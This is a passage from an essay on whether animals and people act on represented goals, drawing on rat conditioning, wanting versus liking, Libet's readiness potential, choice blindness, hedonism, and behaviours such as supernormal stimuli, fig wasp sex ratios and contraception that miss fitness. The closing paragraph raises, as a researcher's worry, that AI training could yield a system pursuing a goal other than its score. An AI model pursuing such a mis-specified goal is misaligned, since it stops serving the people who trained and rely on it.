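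However, the experiments show only that the rat has to *taste* the drink. Tasting also triggers gaping, changes in the gut and a good deal of brain activity, any of which might update the value without the rat feeling anything. Dickinson and Balleine recognise this problem and ask why feelings would have evolved if the underlying processes already carry the information. They answer that psychology must have some biological function. That is a reason to look for a function of feelings, but it isn't evidence that Dickinson and Balleine have found it.

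Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague came closer to testing this in 1995 by giving rats an anti-sickness drug during the second tasting. The tasting then did less to discourage the rats from performing the action that produced the drink. This suggests that nausea matters, but the drug blocks signals that contribute to nausea, so it may also have removed any unconscious process that accompanies the feeling.

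There is some evidence that people can react to a reward without feeling the reaction. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but reported no change in mood. Anselme (2016) also argues that the basic processes behind wanting and enjoying rewards are unconscious. The face experiment was small, though, and people may have had a slight feeling they didn't report.

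### Wanting without liking

Berridge's research separates "liking" a reward from "wanting" it, which usually go together. Rats lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Berridge uses these reactions to measure "liking", and measures "wanting" by how an animal approaches a reward and how hard it works to get it.

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in reward. Such rats will starve with food in front of them, but their faces showed that they still liked sugar. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute "wanting" to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and "liking" to smaller, more fragile ones that don't depend on it. They think drugs can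 make the "wanting" systems oversensitive, which would explain why some addicts crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

Berridge distinguishes ordinary wanting, which involves an explicit goal and a conscious feeling, from "wanting" in quotation marks, which is a pull towards rewards and the cues associated with them. A rat can "want" something without feeling a desire for it.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether this pull depends on remembered pleasure. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who wrote the earlier papers.) They trained 12 rats by sliding a metal lever out of the wall and then squirting water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Each rat went through this at least 50 times. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves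 against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

The experimenters then injected drugs that made the rats crave salt for the first time. The next day, the salt lever came out without salt water. The rats immediately approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

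A stored value such as *V* would still have been negative, because every previous squirt had been disgusting. Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with an equation that, leaving out later events, comes to

"wanting" = learned value + log *κ*

where *κ* (kappa) reflects the animal's present state. Normally *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the learned value counts. Suppose the lever's learned value is −2. If salt hunger raises *κ* to 20, the natural logarithm is about 3, and the lever is now worth +1.

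But *κ* has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, so the rat's brain must have stored the fact that this lever meant salt, as well as how unpleasant the experience was. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rats represented an outcome, and that they didn't need to have enjoyed it before. It is weaker evidence that wanting needs no pleasure at all, because more than 80 per cent of the rats began to show "liking" reactions, such as licking their paws, towards the end of the lever's appearances.

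### Why the two findings may not conflict

Balleine's rats had to taste a food while hungry before hunger affected their lever pressing, whereas the salt-deprived rats didn't have to taste anything first. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that the experiments involve different systems. Balleine's rats had learned an instrumental action that depended on the food's remembered value, while the salt-deprived rats were responding to a Pavlovian cue. Gnawing the lever had never brought them salt, and they approached it as pigeons peck a light that signals grain.

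Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from an incidental feature of Balleine's 1992 experiment, in which rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a flap to reach the food. Hunger had no immediate effect on how often they pressed the lever, but it did affect how often they opened the flap. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, reproduced the difference by making rats perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After an illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. Tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action too. The second action may be partly a Pavlovian response, because it comes just before the reward.

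This may also explain why Robert Rescorla found in the 1990s that illness could reduce lever pressing without a second tasting. His apparatus had no flap, so pressing the lever was closer to the reward.

The same distinction matters for an experiment that seemed to support Tolman, in which rats deprived of salt pressed more if they had been trained with a sodium solution. The online essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a 1983 follow-up by Dickinson and a colleague. For some rats, pressing produced the salty drink and water came free, while for others it was the other way round. Both groups pressed equally often when they needed salt. So the rats may have pressed because being in a place associated with salt excited them, not because they knew that pressing produced it.

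Drugs also separate the two processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found that blocking dopamine receptors stopped a cue for food from increasing rats' lever pressing, but did not stop the rats from learning by taste that a food was worth more when they were hungry.

*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* proposes that the delay before the reward matters more than the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Balleine's rats had to press, walk to the food and open the flap. Salt might also be a special case, since rats can die without it and evolution may have prepared them to seek it. Experimenters could test these explanations by varying the delay and the type of reward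 separately.

The role of dopamine in salt hunger is also uncertain. The salt lever activated brain regions that produce or receive dopamine, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in one of the main regions did not affect salt appetite.

### Can people say why they chose something?

We can ask people why they acted, but their answers are less reliable than they seem. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by features such as the quality of the knit. No one mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

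Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. On their account, people instead explain a choice using common-sense theories about why someone would make it, and an onlooker could do the same.

Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that position may have affected the choice indirectly. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and kept whichever pair seemed best so far, the last pair might have had an advantage because they had just examined it. A shopper who said "I liked the knit" could then have been right that she was judging the knit, but wrong about why that pair seemed better.

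Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues made it easier to check people's explanations. In 2005 they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed the swap straight away only about 13 per cent of the time. Many justified a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

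Both studies test people's reports, and they show that people can sincerely give reasons that didn't cause their choices. But the person holding the wrong photograph may still have picked the original because he wanted the more attractive face, and may have felt that preference as he chose. The experimenters then tricked him into explaining a choice he hadn't made. It's also easier to lose track of a slight preference between two strangers' faces than of a wish to see one's children.

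### Wegner on the feeling of will

The psychologist Daniel Wegner extended this argument from reasons to the sense of having acted on purpose. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), he proposed that we infer that we willed an act when a thought about it comes just before it, the thought matches what happens, and no other cause is obvious. Unconscious processes may produce both the thought and the act, in which case the thought would only seem to cause the act.

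Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999. Two people moved a computer cursor together over pictures of small objects, stopping every so often. One of them was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced a stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The other person heard words through headphones. If she heard "swan" a few seconds before the stop, she was more likely to feel that she had intended the stop than if she heard the word half a minute before or just after.

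The feeling can also be missing when someone does act. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Many helpers sincerely believed the disabled person was typing. But when researchers showed the two people different pictures, the typed messages matched the helper's picture. The helpers were writing meaningful sentences without any sense of doing so, and those sentences must have depended on represented content.

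Wegner makes a good case that the feeling of will is an inference and can be wrong. That doesn't mean conscious intentions never cause anything, just as a straight stick looking bent in water doesn't mean people never see sticks correctly. The cursor experiment was also ambiguous by design, since neither person could easily tell who had caused a stop.

### Libet's clock and Schurger's noise

Benjamin Libet tried to find out whether conscious intentions come early enough to start a movement. In a study published in 1983, he asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot circle a clock face. Afterwards they said where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness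 potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement.

Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing an act before the person is aware of deciding to do it. He thought consciousness could still veto the movement before it began.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another explanation of the early change. Brain activity is always drifting up and down at random. Suppose that someone who is willing to move, but has no reason to do so at any particular moment, moves when this activity happens to cross a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, then in each short interval Δ*t*

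*x* ← *x* + (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

where *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, the activity settles around 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the person moves only when the noise carries the activity up the rest of the way.

Researchers measure the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. In this model, every recording ends with the activity crossing the threshold, so the average rises beforehand. The start of the rise needn't be a decision, because similar rises often fall back without leading to a movement. If the threshold crossing is the decision, it happens much later than the start of the rise, near the time people report the urge to move.

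Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with clicks and asking them to move as soon as they heard one. Activity had already been building up before the clicks that people answered fastest, as the model predicts.

This removes the main reason for thinking that Libet had found an unconscious decision half a second before the movement. It doesn't show that the conscious urge causes the movement, since both might result from the threshold crossing. The reported time of the urge is also doubtful. William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that playing a beep shortly after people pressed a button made them report a later decision time, so they must have been partly inferring when they had decided.

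Libet's experiment concerns only the choice of when to move. His participants had consciously agreed to flex their wrists well before the electrodes detected a readiness potential. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with choices about which charity would receive a donation. They found the readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but little or no sign of it before the others.

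### What happens when experimenters change intentions

A different approach is to change what people intend and see what they do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that did this, on matters such as exercise and condom use. In each, the experimental group came to report stronger intentions than the control group. The average difference was 0.66 standard deviations for intentions and 0.36 for behaviour. Changing people's intentions therefore seems to change their behaviour, but by a good deal less.

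People do better if they also decide when and how to act. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a situation to a response: "If I have finished brushing my teeth, then I will take my pill." In a meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Peter Gollwitzer (2024), the average benefits ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. They were larger when people were strongly motivated and rehearsed the plan.

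This is good evidence that representing a goal and a way to reach it affects what people do, which is hard to reconcile with McFarland's view that intentions are feelings with no effect on behaviour. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of consciousness, because an experimenter can't change a felt intention and leave everything else the same. A programme that strengthens someone's intention to exercise also gives her information, changes how she thinks about exercise, and alters her brain in ways she can't feel.

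If-then plans are a particularly awkward case for the view that conscious wanting has to drive each act. People usually make the plan consciously, but Gollwitzer thinks it works by making the later response more automatic. If he is right, consciously making a plan in the evening might affect what someone does the next morning, when she may barely think about it.

To isolate the effect of consciousness, we would have to keep the represented goal the same and change only whether the person is aware of it. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues came close in 2007. They briefly showed people a picture of a pound or a penny, then let them earn part of that sum by squeezing a handgrip. People squeezed harder for the pound even when they couldn't report which coin they had seen. So the size of a reward can affect effort even when the person isn't aware of it. But the participants knew they were squeezing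 for money, and the result doesn't show whether awareness makes a difference when it is present. Awareness may well be necessary for more complicated tasks, such as planning for next week.

### Is pleasure the only final desire?

Feelings could affect behaviour without being what we ultimately want. Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only to feel pleasure and avoid pain. A hedonist can accept that a mother wants her child to be well, but thinks she wants this because of how it will make her feel.

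Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, gave the classic reply in a sermon published in 1726. He argued that we get pleasure from things because we already want them. A football fan is delighted when her team wins, but someone who doesn't care who wins gets no such pleasure. So the fan must want something other than pleasure.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson think this reply fails. In *Unto Others* (1998), they point out that Butler describes only the end of a longer sequence:

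desire for food → eating → pleasure

This doesn't tell us where the desire for food came from. A hedonist can add an earlier step:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Some pleasures also don't depend on an earlier desire. We can enjoy an unexpected smell of lilac without having wanted to smell anything. Butler does still show that people's enjoyment of getting what they want doesn't prove hedonism, since we would expect them to enjoy it whether or not pleasure was their aim.

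Incentive learning gives Butler's view some support. If Dickinson and Balleine are right, a rat learns through pleasure that a food is worth having, but afterwards it may represent and work for just the food. Pleasure would then explain why the rat has this goal without being the goal itself. A hedonist could answer that the rat is working for the pleasure it expects. Devaluation can't settle which view is right, because the food and the pleasure of eating it lose their value together.

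Sober and Wilson turned to evolution instead. They asked which motives would most reliably make parents help their children when they need it, since selection favours parents who do. A purely hedonistic parent helps only if she notices that the child is in trouble, feels distressed by it, and believes that helping is the best way to feel better. A parent who wants the child to be safe for the child's own sake doesn't need the distress or that belief. A parent could also have both motives, and each could work when the other failed.

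Suppose concern for the child would make a parent help in 90 emergencies out of 100, and the wish to relieve her own distress would make her help in 80. If the two motives fail independently, both fail in 2 cases out of 100 (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so a parent with both helps in 98. Sober and Wilson conclude that selection probably gave parents both kinds of final desire. They see no reason why concern for the child would have been harder to evolve, since an animal that can believe its child is in danger should also be able to want it to be safe.

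The calculation holds only if the two motives fail independently. A parent too tired to notice that the child is in trouble won't act on either one. The philosopher Stephen Stich makes a more serious objection. Sober and Wilson assume that a hedonistic parent helps because she believes it will make her feel better, and that she could lose this belief if she came across evidence against it. But selection could have made the belief almost impossible to shake, or made a child's distress so painful that the parent almost always acts. A hedonistic parent might then be as reliable as any other. Even if she were less reliable, selection doesn't always produce the most reliable design.

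The evolutionary argument therefore shows that a final desire for a child's welfare could easily have evolved, but not that it did. To find out, we need evidence about proximate causes. Daniel Batson's experiments on helping provide some, using a method similar to outcome devaluation. If people help only to relieve their own distress, they should stop helping when they have an easier way to relieve it.

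In a 1981 study, Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Some students could leave after watching two shocks, while others would have to watch all ten if they didn't help. The researchers also led some students to think Elaine was very similar to them, which they expected to increase empathy.

| Elaine seemed | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
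|---|---|---|
| Unlike the student | 18% agreed | 64% agreed |
| Like the student | 91% agreed | 82% agreed |

The students who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly chose to leave if they could, as we would expect if they wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable. Most of those who thought she was like them agreed to take her place, even when they could have left and been spared the sight. (The experiment ended once they had answered, and nobody received any shocks.)

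A hedonist can reply that these students expected to feel guilty afterwards, or to go on imagining Elaine's pain, so leaving would not have relieved their distress. Batson ran further experiments to rule out such motives one at a time, for example by giving people a good excuse for not helping, and those who felt empathy still tended to help. The 1981 study had only 44 students, and nobody can rule out every future pleasure or pain that a hedonist might suggest. But with each new suggestion, the hedonist has to explain why people who feel empathy turn down the easier ways of feeling better, whereas a desire for the other person's welfare explains it directly.

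## What organisms do when fitness and its cues come apart

A parent may help her child for the child's own sake or to relieve her own distress, but neither motive is a desire for fitness. We can test whether organisms also aim at fitness by looking for situations where a cue that once predicted reproductive success no longer does. An organism that aims at fitness should stop following the cue when it has evidence that the cue is misleading, while one that executes adaptations should keep following it.

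The best evidence therefore comes from animals that persist in a mistake despite signs that it is one, and from experiments that change either a cue or its effect on fitness while keeping the other the same.

### Exaggerated cues

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports that in the closely related yellow-legged gull, parents feed their chicks more when the chicks peck more. When Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed newly hatched herring gull chicks various models, a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a lifelike plaster head. Tinbergen also described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on an artificial egg far bigger than its own.

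Ethologists call such objects supernormal stimuli because animals respond to them more strongly than to the natural object. No gull has a bill like the rod, so a chick that preferred thin, red, high-contrast things used to do as well as one that recognised its parents, and selection did not remove the preference.

The chick is weak evidence against the view that organisms aim at fitness, since it has just hatched and knows almost nothing about gulls. Adult animals that persist in a mistake are better evidence. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reports that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the bottles and to small bumps on the glass, which reflect light much as the beetles' pitted bodies do.

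The researchers then put four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted them. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), none of the males left unless the researchers moved them. One stayed while ants bit his exposed genitals.

Gwynne later told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that males make sperm with little effort, so an occasional mistake does them little harm. This explains well why they mount the bottles. Before there were bottles, a male that stopped to check every large, shiny brown object might have lost more matings to rivals than he gained by avoiding mistakes. Gwynne's explanation works less well for why they stay, because a male that was trying to leave offspring should have given up when the bottle did nothing and the ants arrived.

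### Feeding the wrong chick

A young cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of a reed warbler's nest, and the warblers then feed it until it is several times their size. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported that a single cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers. They put a young blackbird or thrush in a reed warbler's nest, and the warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo of the same size. When the researchers also played recordings of a begging cuckoo, the warblers brought about as much as they bring a cuckoo.

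The same researchers later found that reed warblers respond to the total area of open mouths in the nest and to the rate of calling. Both are good guides to how much food a warbler's own brood needs. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, and it makes up for this by calling faster.

Whether the trick works depends on the host. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a similar experiment with barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Recordings of cuckoo chicks didn't make the swallows bring more food, and the males brought less. The calls may not have matched whatever makes a swallow feed its young, so the swallows needn't have recognised an impostor.

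When a reed warbler feeds a huge cuckoo chick, that doesn't by itself show that the bird isn't trying to maximise its expected fitness, because feeding whatever is in the nest may be the best rule available. Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993 that learning to recognise its own chicks is dangerous for a host of this kind. A bird that learned from its first brood would do well if the brood was its own. If the first brood was a cuckoo, the bird would learn that its chicks look like cuckoos, and would reject its own young for the rest of its life. The recordings are better evidence that warblers aren't trying to maximise fitness, because they changed how much the warblers fed a chick without changing the chick's relationship to them.

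### Ecological traps

Sometimes a changed environment misleads a whole population. In an ecological trap, animals prefer a place where they reproduce less well than they would somewhere else within reach. (An animal that nests in a poor place because stronger rivals hold the good ones is not in a trap.)

Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light its surface reflects. Near a stream in Hungary, György Kriska and colleagues found them laying eggs on a dry asphalt road, where the eggs would die. Asphalt can polarise light more strongly than water. When the researchers laid out test surfaces, the mayflies gathered over shiny black plastic and ignored dull black cloth.

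Solar panels attract mayflies and other water insects for the same reason. In 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues divided some panels with thin white lines, which break up the polarised reflection, and these panels attracted less than a tenth as many insects. Changing the cue changed where the insects went, although an egg laid on a panel was as certain to die as before.

### Wasps that seem to calculate

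Some animals, such as pollinating fig wasps, adjust their behaviour so well that they seem to calculate its effect on their fitness. One or more females enter a fig, lay their eggs in its flowers and die there. Their offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters fly off. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a mother can affect how many of each she has.

A mother who is alone in a fig needs only a few sons, because they compete with one another to mate with their sisters. If other mothers' daughters are there too, additional sons are worth more. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton calculated the proportion of sons that selection should favour when *n* mothers share a patch:

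proportion of sons = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*

For two mothers, the predicted fraction of sons is a quarter. To see why, suppose each lays 100 eggs, and the second lays 25 sons and 75 daughters. We can measure the first mother's success by adding the number of her daughters to the number of females her sons mate with.

| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10/35 of 165 = 47 | 137 |
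| 25 | 75 | 25/50 of 150 = 75 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 50/75 of 125 = 83 | 133 |

She does best by laying 25 sons as well. (Inbreeding and the wasps' unusual genetics lower the best proportion slightly.)

Real fig wasps produce close to the proportion of sons that Hamilton's formula predicts. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical figures of 10 per cent sons for one mother, 25 per cent for two and 40 per cent for four. The formula gives 25 per cent for two and 37.5 per cent for four.

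A wasp could produce these figures without counting the other females in the fig. Suppose every female lays 20 sons first, then daughters until she runs out of time or space. When more females share a fig, they get in each other's way and each lays fewer eggs, so a larger share of her eggs are sons.

| Mothers in the fig | Eggs each one lays | Sons each one lays | Proportion of sons |
|---|---|---|---|
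| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The egg numbers in this table are invented, but Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, found that five fig wasp species lay most of their sons early. They let one female into each fig and killed some of the females with ether after an hour. Sons made up 66 to 70 per cent of the offspring from that first hour, but only 14 to 21 per cent of the total offspring of females that lived out their natural span.

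Calculation and the sons-first rule predict different sex ratios in very crowded figs. Under Hamilton's formula, the proportion of sons should never rise above half, however many mothers there are. Under the sons-first rule it can, because each female may have to stop while she is still laying mostly sons. Wang and colleagues put up to 70 females of one species into a fig together, and the proportion of sons reached 70 per cent. In three other species, females that entered the fig at intervals, and so interfered with each other less, had a lower proportion of sons than females that entered together.

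Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, argue that earlier researchers exaggerated how closely fig wasps fit the theory. They also use fitness calculations to explain why selection might have stopped at a simple rule. A lone mother who lays only 10 per cent sons has 80 per cent higher fitness than one who lays equal numbers of sons and daughters. Once most females lay more daughters than sons, adjusting the proportion to the number of mothers adds much less. So selection strongly favoured having more daughters than sons, and the finer adjustment could be almost a by-product of the order in which the eggs are laid.

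*Nasonia*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, does more than this, because it uses information about its competitors. *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (2004) reports that a female lays a higher proportion of sons mainly when she finds eggs that other females have laid, and to a lesser extent when the other females are present. But she can detect both the eggs and the other wasps, so she could do this without representing how many grandchildren she will have.

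### Sugar and contraception

People are a harder test for the executor view because they can understand what fitness is. Sweetness used to be a good guide to ripe fruit and other sources of energy. Now it leads many people to eat more sugar than is good for them, and telling them so doesn't make sugar taste worse. People also enjoy artificially sweetened drinks even when they know the drinks contain almost no energy.

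Someone who learns that sugar is harming her may well eat less of it, but probably for the sake of her health or her teeth. These are her own goals, and she can weigh them against the taste. The pleasure of eating sugar and the knowledge that it harms her influence her behaviour separately, and neither needs to involve a desire for descendants.

Contraception separates fitness from its cues much more directly. A desire for sex used to be enough to produce children. People who use contraception act on that desire but deliberately prevent its main effect on fitness. They do this because they understand that sex can lead to reproduction.

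### Status without more children

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining called this kind of behaviour the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the evolutionary study of human social behaviour. He took the field to assume, at base, that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their share of the genes in the next generation. But in modern cities, wealthier and more successful people generally had fewer children. He found the opposite only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and complained that sociobiologists usually cited these people as evidence.

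Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, replied that sociobiologists had been using the wrong measure. In a representative sample of French-Canadian men, he too found no relationship between status and number of children. He then used information about the men's sex lives to estimate how many children they would have had without contraception. Status accounted for up to 62 per cent of the variation in these estimates.

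For example, if each act of intercourse has a 3 per cent chance of leading to conception, a man who has sex 50 times in a year with one woman has a 78 per cent chance of making her pregnant (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78). If he instead has sex 25 times with each of two women, the chance is 53 per cent for each, so he can expect 1.07 pregnancies. The expected number of pregnancies therefore depends on both the number of partners and the frequency of sex.

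In *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, Kanazawa found a similar pattern in a large American sample. Wealthy men had sex more often and with more partners than poor men, but didn't have more children.

Pérusse thought his results showed that evolutionary explanations still apply to modern societies. They do show this if the explanation is that men have inherited motives that used to lead to children. But they are evidence against the idea that the men are after children or descendants, because those with the most opportunities to father children mostly didn't use them for that purpose. The results also don't show that men seek status *in order to* have sex. High-status men might have more partners because women find status attractive, or because the same confidence helps them both at work and with women.

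### Do small families pay off later?

Someone who thinks organisms maximise reproductive success can reply that this is not the same as maximising births, as Mace points out in *When not to have another baby*. A couple whose six children each have one child will have six grandchildren, while a couple whose three children each have three will have nine. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of such a trade-off among Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

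Modern life could have strengthened the trade-off. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains that children no longer help provide for the family, relatives are less often available to help, and good jobs require a long and expensive education. If wealth passes down the generations and eventually leads to more descendants, parents who have two children and educate them well might be maximising their fitness after all.

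Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using records of 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They knew the size of the family each person grew up in and traced all of these people's descendants up to 2009.

Small families did help children succeed. After adjusting for the parents' social position and other differences, Goodman and colleagues found that people from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. Weaker advantages persisted in the original parents' great-grandchildren, and the benefits were largest in families that were already well off.

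These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people from smaller families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they did not have more children.

To measure fitness over several generations, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the person born in Uppsala. For example, a newborn great-grandchild who could expect to have 1.8 children would add 0.125 × 1.8 = 0.225 to that person's fitness. Fitness rose with family size in an almost straight line over the whole range, rather than rising and then falling as it would if people did best by having a moderate number of children. The average person in the study had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have produced the most descendants.

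This is strong evidence against the idea that these people's small families maximised their fitness, but it comes from one region of a country with a generous welfare state. Wealth might make more difference to survival somewhere poorer, or in a future famine. People who had many children may also have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show, such as being healthier. Goodman and colleagues also had to assume that Swedish birth and death rates would stay as they were in 2009.

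In the Swedish data, men from better-off families had more children than other men, mainly because fewer of them remained childless. This also doesn't entirely fit the pattern of successful people having fewer children, but it agrees with Vining's account, because many of these men became fathers during the years Vining considered exceptional. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found the more usual pattern in Chile, where, among women past childbearing, those of higher social position had fewer children.

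Researchers still disagree about whether low fertility can be adaptive. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a recent review, describes parents in competitive societies as trying to maximise their children's long-term reproductive success, but notes research suggesting that having many children and investing less in each may leave more descendants. Even if small families maximised fitness somewhere, we would still need to know whether the parents wanted more descendants or wanted their children to have good lives.

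### Has selection simply not caught up?

Another common reply is that contraception is too recent for selection to have adapted people to it. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this "adaptive lag" among several evolutionary explanations of small families. Adaptive lag may well explain why people have few children, but it implies that maximising fitness is not their goal. If it were, they could change their behaviour as soon as they understood how contraception affects the number of their descendants, without waiting for selection. Similarly, a rat that wants food stops pressing a lever when it learns that pressing no longer affects whether it gets food.

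Contraceptive technology also can't be the whole explanation. Birth rates in France began to fall around the end of the eighteenth century, long before the pill. Couples then had to rely mainly on withdrawal and abstinence, which take effort and reduce pleasure, so many must have wanted fairly strongly to avoid having another child.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has a theory of where this wish might come from. As Goodman and colleagues summarise it, people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because wealth and status used to help children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can always spend more on a child's education, while almost all children survive whatever their parents spend. The old motives therefore lead parents to keep investing in a few children beyond the point where it increases their fitness.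 The Swedish results fit this theory well, although they don't show what the parents were thinking.

### Wanting children and wanting genes

Many people want children, not just sex or status. In 2012 Gary and Sandra Brase studied baby fever, the strong desire to have a baby. They found three main influences on it: pleasant experiences with babies, unpleasant ones such as crying and dirty nappies, and what people would have to give up to have a child. These are roughly the influences we would expect if people wanted a baby to love and look after. That aim is different from spreading one's genes, and some choices serve only one of the two.

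| Choice | A child to bring up | More copies of one's genes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting an unrelated baby | Yes | No |
| Becoming pregnant with a stranger's egg | Yes | No |
| Donating sperm to strangers | No | Yes |
| Paying for a sister's fertility treatment | No | Yes |

If a man wanted as much genetic representation as possible, donating sperm would be a very efficient way to get it, because other people would provide nearly all the money and care his children needed. Few men try to donate as often as they can. Exceptions include a Dutch donor with at least 550 children, whom a court ordered to stop in 2023. He shows that a person can pursue something very like fitness, though he may have wanted to help childless families or enjoyed being in demand.

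People often do care about genetic relatedness. Many infertile couples try hard to have a child of their own before considering adoption, and some men withdraw from a child when they learn that another man is the father. But wanting a genetic child is different from wanting one's genes represented in the next generation. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a full sibling's child carries a quarter. Someone who wanted only to pass on her genes should therefore be as pleased by two additional nieces as by a child of her own, but a woman who longs for a baby is unlikely to feel that way.

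Together, the human cases make it very unlikely that most people represent fitness as a goal, even unconsciously, because they rarely use what they know about contraception, sperm donation and their own relatives to increase their fitness.

### Missing fitness while pursuing something else

People who miss opportunities to increase their fitness can still be acting on goals. Suppose a couple use contraception because they want to finish their training before they have a child. If they discover that their pills don't work, they will switch to another method. If they decide not to wait, they will stop using contraception. Their behaviour depends on what they believe it will achieve and on whether they still want that outcome, as Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria require. Contraception is good evidence against fitness as a goal because the people using it are clearly acting on a different one.

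A male jewel beetle that mounts a brown bottle may represent a mate and mistake the bottle for one, or the bottle's shine may trigger mounting without his representing anything. We can't tell which from the mounting alone, because he would behave the same way and leave the same number of offspring in both cases. To find out, an experimenter would have to change what the beetle has learned about bottles, or how much he wants to mate, and see whether he still lands on the glass.

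## Does evolution show what goals training will produce?

Natural selection favours traits that help organisms reproduce, yet it produced people who use contraception. Some AI researchers see this as a warning about training. Engineers also strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, and they might end up with a system whose goal is something other than a good score.

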